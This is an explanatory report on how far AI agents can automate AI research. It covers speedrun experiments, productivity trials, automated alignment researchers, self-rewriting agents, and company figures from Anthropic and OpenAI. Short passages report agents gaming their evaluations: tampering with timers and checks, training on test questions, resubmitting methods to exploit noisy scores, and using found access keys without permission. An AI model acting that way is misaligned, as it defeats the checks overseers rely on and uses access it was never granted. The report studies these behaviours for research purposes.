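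The estimated average of 24 hours per record is probably too low. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records.

METR then let six models work alone, each with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days for its own running costs and its experiments. The agents started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. METR summarised each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below this amount.

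Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a speed-up of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other two models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. At METR's rate, people would have achieved a speed-up of about 4% for $10,000.

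The horizons depend heavily on the uncertain cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human progress costs as much as in the last row, these agents were already competitive for budgets around $10,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of those experiments. METR does not expect a cheaper setup to change the horizons dramatically or to raise the largest speed-up much.

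The contest's maintainer reviewed the main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted about 70% of them. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, which the model had found by timing each step of its runs. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He rejected some tricks, such as stopping training when the model first reached the target. METR had already moved the timer and the accuracy check out of the agents' reach after agents tried to cheat in earlier versions.

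#### Did human progress get harder?

The study's results for human researchers are relevant to a different 2017 claim, that returns diminish. The labour needed to cut training time by a further 1% hardly changed as that time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's growth equation, this means that β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find, was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

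The early records had been much cheaper, at about $200 for each 1% improvement, because contributors mostly used techniques that other people had already invented. The cost rose more than tenfold once those techniques ran out. But the $200 excludes the cost of inventing them, so the rise is partly due to contributors paying for the research themselves. This is weak evidence against diminishing returns, because it comes from one small problem and rough estimates of people's time.

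#### How far the contest generalises

An April note by METR (2026) lists reasons for caution about any speedrun result. The model being trained has only 124 million parameters (weights), and what helps it may not help one a thousand times larger. Pretraining is only one part of AI R&D. Agents may also reproduce solutions from their training data, which happened when METR started some runs from an older record. METR left those runs out of its main results for this reason, and found no sign that the agents could recall any records after number 78.

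The models in the July study were also no longer the newest, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* noted. Prime Intellect has tested newer models in a related contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes to only a few parts of the training method. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May, Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. This 2% improvement came from work by two agents that totaled about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours.

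Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 18 models. Fable 5, a later model from Anthropic, reduced the number of training steps needed to 3,010 after a day and 2,726 after almost nine days. Prime Intellect's percentages imply a starting point of 3,290 steps, so Fable 5 cut the number by about 17%, compared with about 8% for Opus 4.8. These are the company's own figures and they do not measure cost, but they suggest that METR's results may already understate what agents can do alone.

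### Why early gains run out

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, who both work at METR, explain the pattern in these results with a model of apple-picking. Possible improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while people are slower and can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left is:

λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

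Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term is the fruit on the lower branches, which both can pick. The second is the amount of fruit higher up, which decreases only when people work.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the agent can reach 30 of them. For each $1,000 spent on the agent, it picks half of the apples left within its reach. For each $1,000 spent on people, they pick a tenth of all the apples left on the tree.

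| Spending | Apples the agent picks alone | Apples people pick alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 22.5 | 19 |
| $3,000 | 26 | 27 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 65 |

After the first $1,000, the agent looks 50% more productive than people. But it stops at 30 apples, whereas its initial rate would yield 150 for $10,000, more than the tree holds. Running it again would add almost nothing. An impressive first result, such as 20 improvements in two days, is therefore a poor guide to what the same agent would contribute over a year.

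The agent's expenditure horizon in this example is just under $3,000. But a sensible manager would switch to people after about $1,300, when the next dollar starts to buy more from them than from the agent. The horizon thus overstates how much the agent saves.

Agents improve code most when nobody has optimised it carefully, and least when a similar agent has already worked on it. This may be why Klarna doubled its training speed while Gemini's training time fell by only 1%. Record 78 of the speedrun already included some improvements by AI systems, which probably made METR's agents look weaker than they would have on code written only by people.

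In most growth models, better AI permanently speeds up research. In the apple-picking model, progress jumps once, when the agent clears the lower branches, and people then go on picking at the same percentage rate as before. Cunningham and Shetty contrast these shallow gains with deeper ideas such as Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights that a person developed in the speedrun contest. Muon cut training time there by 21%, and developers now use it to train much larger models. Two of the contest's AI-assisted records cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

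Progress with AI can still be fast under this model. A more capable agent reaches higher branches, so each new generation brings another jump, and frequent jumps would look like steady acceleration. Progress becomes self-sustaining if each generation improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. That depends on how many apples hang just above current agents' reach, which nobody knows. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives people and the human discoveries that open up new work for agents.

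Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of what an agent could add to a well-optimised algorithm in March 2026 ranged from a week to a month of professional work. The best horizon METR later measured was $3,300, or only 22 hours at its assumed wage. The lower figure may be because people and agents had already searched the speedrun thoroughly for improvements.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch mostly don't change the system that does the searching. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, comes closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI. It is named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. That machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version was not feasible until agents based on language models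 appeared.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with testing. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly selects some of them as parents. Each parent changes its own code to produce a new agent, which the system tests. Successful agents join the archive, and later rounds can branch from any of them, so the system can return to an older agent if a promising line of changes stops producing improvements.

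Only the agent's scaffolding changes. The language model's weights stay fixed, and so do the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. The paper leaves changes to those rules for future work.

This is more recursive than AlphaEvolve in one respect. Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at the next rewrite. But a rising score on coding tests does not prove that the agent has become better at rewriting without a swap test between early and late agents.

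Gains of this kind should also level off if the model stays fixed. Better scaffolding can keep an agent from losing its place in a long file or make it check its work, but it cannot add knowledge or reasoning ability that the model did not gain in training. Yudkowsky's imagined seed AI did not have this limit, because all of its intelligence lay in code it could edit. To keep improving, an agent built on a fixed model would have to help train a new one, which brings back the months of delay and the cost of computing power.

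Related systems handle these fixed rules differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), uses a different search rule, which judges agents by their descendants and so selects for the ability to improve as well as for good performance. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can rewrite their own self-modification procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that they made gains across several domains. Making the procedure editable removes one of the fixed parts, but the language model, which is more important, stays fixed.

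### Research without an automatic scorer

All of these systems depend on a test that runs without people.

| System | What it changes | What stays fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program for a given task | The language model and the scorer | For example, the running time of a kernel |
| autoresearch | Training code for a small model | The agent and the time per experiment | The small model's prediction error |
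| Agents in METR's study | The speedrun's training code | The agent, the chips and the target accuracy | Training time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The language model and the selection rules | Results on coding tasks |

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic scorer. A language model can grade hard-to-measure qualities such as a program's simplicity, but they had not optimised the system for this. Lambert's objection that AI automates only research with narrow targets therefore applies to every system in the table. These systems' successes are not evidence that AI can choose a research question or notice that a measure has stopped tracking what people care about. The tricks that the speedrun's maintainer rejected improved the score but made the method worse.

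Some research has a clear score that is expensive to measure. Checking a speedrun record takes repeated runs of under two minutes each, but METR notes that the effect of a new pretraining method on a leading model may become clear only after millions of dollars of training. At $1 million each, Karpathy's 700 experiments would have cost $700 million. Trials on small models are cheaper, but their results may not carry over to large ones.

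Still, much of AI R&D is making things faster or cheaper, and a scorer for that work is often easy to build. Karpathy argued that agents can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, including through a smaller stand-in. Novikov and colleagues expect people to build more scorers as the benefits become clear, which would let such systems work on more problems without being changed themselves.

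Building a good scorer can itself be a research project. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery. The experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions, because important details of a problem often emerged only after the first results.

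## Studies of coding agents and research agents at work

Most of the work in an AI company can't be scored automatically. For example, engineers repair code that other people wrote, and researchers decide what a confusing result means. Researchers have studied how much AI adds to such work by timing people with and without it, following developers as they adopted it, and giving agents problems that people had also worked on. The usual measure for people is uplift, which is how many times faster they work with AI than without it.

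### Trials with and without AI

In the best-known trial, uplift was below one. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR between February and June 2025. All were regular contributors to large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

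Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, an uplift of about 0.84. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

Screen recordings help explain the delay. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could tell them little they didn't already know.

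With AI, developers also wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task. Measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large gain, even though the tasks took longer. This is a reason for caution about any study or company that uses that measure.

The 19% figure comes from 16 developers working on mature projects with tools that are now long out of date. METR (2026) tried to update it with an experiment that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown.

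METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it.

For example, suppose a developer has one such task and ten ordinary ones that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 40 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, researchers will measure a drop from 20 hours to 18, a saving of 10% instead of 50%.

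The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks from the study that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended new projects were also left out because they were hard to describe as neat tasks.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate the size of the bias. The overall speed-up in METR's data is about 6%, rising to about 20% under assumptions the author deliberately chose to favour AI. For the speed-up to be several-fold, the missing tasks and developers would have to differ from the observed ones far more than the author assumed. This is possible, since the most enthusiastic users are the people most likely to be missing.

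Agents have also made it harder to measure how long tasks take, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and could not tell how much time they had spent on the task. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, fixed tasks, and designs in which each person works either always or never with AI. The last option would stop people from choosing tasks strategically, but it would deter even more of the keenest AI users. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains in value, because people who have AI often take on different work. METR regards such surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence, since people can misjudge their own speed, as developers did in 2025 when they wrongly thought AI had made them faster.

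### Where the time goes once code is cheap

Company records include people who would refuse to join a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025: to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.

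The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues based their estimates on the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months. They measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same.

The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of this rise came from changes that affected everyone, and the more conservative estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Developers gained about 12% when they first adopted AI, and the rest came gradually as they used it more. The gradual gain is harder to interpret because productive developers also use AI more.

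The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. It is therefore unlikely that developers simply gamed the target. However, these checks do not measure how much useful work the added code did, especially since AI-assisted code can be longer for the same task.

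Review then became the scarce step. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The company responded by handing much of the reviewing to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
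| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Speeding up one step created a bottleneck at the next, as Chollet's 2017 essay predicted, but the company noticed it and found a way round it, as Yudkowsky's reply predicted. We don't yet know what harm the workaround did, if any. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes did not cluster after AI-written code, but He and colleagues warn that these measures don't capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

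The company was also close to an ideal case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimated gain in older ones was 12% and could have been due to chance. This fits METR's early finding about mature projects.

#### From code to finished software

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

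The effect shrinks at each stage between writing code and publishing software:

| Stage | Output after adopting all three generations, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that the two inputs replace each other poorly. To see what this implies, suppose that output depends equally on code and human review:

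output = (½ · code^(−3) + ½ · review^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If the amount of review stays fixed, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. People can do better if they spend the saved time reviewing.

The decline from 17.3 to 1.3 probably exaggerates the bottleneck, however. If AI writes longer code for the same task or saves its work more often, the early counts rise without more work getting done. Comparing pull requests with releases is a better guide to the bottleneck than comparing lines with releases, though AI may inflate pull requests too.

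Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but use of new apps in the three months after launch has not risen. The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or users have not found them yet. The study leaves out most software that companies build for their own use.

#### Is this the bottleneck predicted in 2017?

The pattern matches Chollet's bottleneck mechanism well, but the bottleneck has let more through with each generation of tools. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and all three generations together raised them by 30%. A bottleneck that loosens in this way slows progress but does not make it linear.

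Neither study concerns an AI laboratory, where the steps are different. A researcher there can run a new experiment the same day, without preparing a release or waiting for customers, so the last and narrowest stages in the table may hardly matter. But the experiment needs chips, and ordinary software development uses far fewer of them.

The closest evidence on AI developers comes from their public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI-written code. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such code, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. That gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor,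 so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code. In a group that the paper calls "fleet operators", human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Code may therefore be bypassing human review in AI development too, but public projects are a poor guide to the private code behind leading models.

### Research tasks with an automatic score

Agents can also attempt research on their own. RE-Bench, an early test, compared agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under the same time limits. Like METR's later speedrun study, it used problems whose results a program could score.

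*PostTrainBench* (2026) applies this approach to a whole stage of model development. An agent receives a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one high-end chip. It has to find data, choose a training method and raise the model's score. In the original study, the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models averaged 51.1%.

Newer agents have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-4B, one of the base models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as agents:

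| Benchmark | Base model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 0.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.1 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 6.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 0.0 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 0.4 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 4.5 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

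GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the average gap between the base model and the developer's version. The agents trained for one benchmark at a time, whereas the developer needed a single model that was good at everything, so the result does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol can do 79% of a post-training team's job. Lambert's hardest problem, improving one ability without damaging the others, hardly arises in this test. However, the developer's team had far more than the agents' ten hours and one chip.

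In the original study, some agents also trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of making one, and used access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

Better scaffolding helps too. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised PostTrainBench results by organising the search for data or by separating planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself generates post-training practice tasks, which developers can use to make a model better at training models. If that skill carried over to the next generation of models, it would supply a missing part of the self-improvement loop. A swap test between earlier and later models could show whether it does.

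#### Automated alignment researchers

The strongest result for agents so far comes from alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and answering disguised harmful requests.

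Five copies of Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier results, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and shared its score with the others. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that the method closed. It combined several benchmarks, and a method had to improve on all of them to score above zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

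For all ten problems, the best method also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Both results make it unlikely that the agents had merely found ways to raise their scores without improving behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

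Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, for two reasons. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would typically be about five points too high. Some agents tried to exploit this randomness by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating the study found.

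The experiment shows that agents can search a well-defined space of methods cheaply and with little supervision, but it did not test how the same 28 people would have done with two days, a chip and the chance to revise.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A model can therefore do useful work on a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose among its solutions. The trial also aimed to improve behaviour, so it gives no evidence that the resulting model would be a better researcher.

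### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on problems that no program could score. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that no longer resemble its earlier data. An agent had to write a paper on each question, and the original authors reviewed the result.

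The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for their running costs and additional money for chips. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The engineering went better than predicted, since most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

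The two research papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers found the agents' initial ideas sensible and similar to their own, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and abandoned them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time trying to show that no good detector existed, which its failed attempts could not establish.

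Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They had asked AI reviewers for criticism, and their own review program never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, in case the first setup had limited the agent. This agent found a more realistic data set but still ran experiments that were too small, and its paper made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

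Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents fell short of a good conference paper, but no human researcher attempted the same task with the same six-day deadline, so we don't know how far they fell short of what a person could do. The same mistakes appeared with two models and two kinds of scaffolding, so how the agents failed is more informative than their scores.

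*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger study of research ideas, had a similar result. Reviewers rated agents' proposals alongside papers from 2026 without being told which were which. In one comparison, the proposals scored about 11 points lower than the papers overall on a 100-point scale, and about 15 points lower on likelihood of success. But the reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so the blinding did not work well. The human ideas also had an advantage over the untested proposals because they had survived long enough to become papers.

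### What separates the successes from the failures

With a clear score, an agent can tell whether a change has helped. The alignment agents could try about 150 methods, most of which failed, and keep the best. In the open-ended projects, a failed experiment could mean that the idea was wrong, the data set was too small or the test was badly designed. Choosing between these explanations takes research judgement, and the agents tended to blame the idea.

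Task length also matters, though less than the contrast between 30-minute training runs and six-day projects suggests. The alignment agents kept improving their results for many hours. They began each attempt in a fresh session with notes on what they had tried, whereas the agents in the open-ended projects increasingly forgot their instructions. But the agents in the open-ended projects had settled on a weak approach within the first day, so more time would probably not have saved the projects. The delay before an agent gets reliable feedback may matter more than the total length of the work. No study has varied the scoring, length and openness of a task separately, so their relative importance is still uncertain.

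Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Even the agents that chose their own direction relied on human judgement, because people had already decided which behaviours to fix and how to measure them. The agents only had to choose a method, and the literature often contained an obvious one. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach.

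Developers might become able to score judgement itself. The AI reviewers in the open-ended projects identified weaknesses that the agents failed to fix, and developers could train agents to write papers that such reviewers accept. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents' own reviews were also too mild, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" where the experts saw no case for acceptance.

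How much these failures would slow an AI company depends on how much of its research is open-ended, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know that share. If most progress comes from scaling models up and fixing what breaks, as Favaro and Clark argue, agents could greatly speed up that progress even if they could not write a good conference paper.

Even work with a clear score can become slow to test. Chen and colleagues expect some alignment failures to appear only when a model works for days at a time. Five agents sharing 150 half-hour training runs would finish in about 15 hours, but the same search would take 60 days if each trial took two days.

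## What AI companies report about automating their own research

AI companies have records that outside researchers lack, including every change to their code, every session with an agent and the test scores of unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures from these records. The figures cover three different quantities, and each can rise without AI speeding up research:

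| Quantity | What it counts | How it can rise without AI speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | The part of new code that AI wrote | AI writes what engineers would otherwise have typed |
| Output per engineer | The code each person produces | The code gets longer, or covers less important work |
| Research progress | How fast new models get better | The company adds chips or staff |

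Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. If she now writes 20 and an agent writes 80, AI's share is 80% but output has not changed. If she still writes 100 and the agent adds 700, AI's share is 88% and output has grown eightfold. Similar code shares can therefore accompany no gain in output or a very large one, and neither code share nor lines written shows whether the company trained a better model sooner.

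### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the February 2025 release of Claude Code. People typed less than a fifth of the lines, because the remainder also includes code generated by other software and some of Claude's lines that Anthropic couldn't trace. Company leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

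At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years, and the rise coincided with the arrival of coding agents. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines of code with AI than without it but took longer to finish their tasks.

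Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on these fixes, so they did not shorten the development of its next model by four years.

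Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they merge, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website.

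#### Tests of research skill

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

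Anthropic's speedup is much larger than the gain of about 1.5% by the best agent in METR's speedrun study. But people had spent almost two years optimising the speedrun code, whereas Anthropic's starting code evidently left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on the starting code and does not predict savings in real training runs. The comparison between models is more informative. In a year, the result rose from 1.6 doublings of speed to 5.7 on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

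In a harder test, Anthropic measured how well models choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments in researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It judged the model's idea better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

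The researcher is known to have chosen badly at these moments, so a score above 50% does not mean the model has better judgement overall. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% are typical of the two kinds of moment, a model would win half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly about two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, though a Claude model judged all the comparisons.

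Anthropic's agents have also carried out a whole alignment project, which tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A strong model trained on correct answers outperforms its weak supervisor, and the score was the share of this gap that a method closed. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

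Because choosing goals remains a weakness, Anthropic wrote in June that recursive self-improvement, in its strong sense of the term, had not arrived.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which is meant to cover research as well as code. The index estimates how much of the company's AI R&D Claude "leads". "Leads" refers to level AL4 on the index's scale, at which people still supervise Claude's work. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

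Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model that reads the record of a project may miss what people contributed in conversation. Its ratings may also be too generous, like those of the AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

Even an accurate index would measure who does the work, not how fast research goes. Suppose the 26% had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none. If nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from the other 74%, where Claude assists people who are still in charge.

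### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI publicly set itself deadlines to build an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by its own measurements it had met the first deadline, and it left the second unchanged. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or a limit on how often people may step in.

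OpenAI's researchers often step in when they work with coding agents. The company used an AI classifier to judge these sessions, leaving out those with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are shorter than those in the definition, which last a few days.

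OpenAI also reported that by mid-August the median member of its research staff used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for about 25 hours, or 3.1 times as long. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers agents could replace. The ratio would rise if an agent took twice as long over the same task.

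Two other findings are closer to research:

- *Experiments.* The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown a good deal, so agents cannot take all the credit.
- *Types of work.* OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of R&D tasks. Between January and August, agents did more of every kind of work, including technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction. This measure counts text, however, and a decision that redirects a whole project can take one sentence.

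Falling demand for technical support at OpenAI may be the most convincing evidence, though it supports only a modest claim. Fewer researchers now ask for help in one of the company's main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel they have moved to. Attendance also fell at the regular hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Verbose code from an agent inflates counts of lines written, but not these measures. They show that agents have eased one real bottleneck, but not how much sooner new models arrive as a result.

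OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and chips may become scarcer relative to ideas. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

### Google's share of AI-written code

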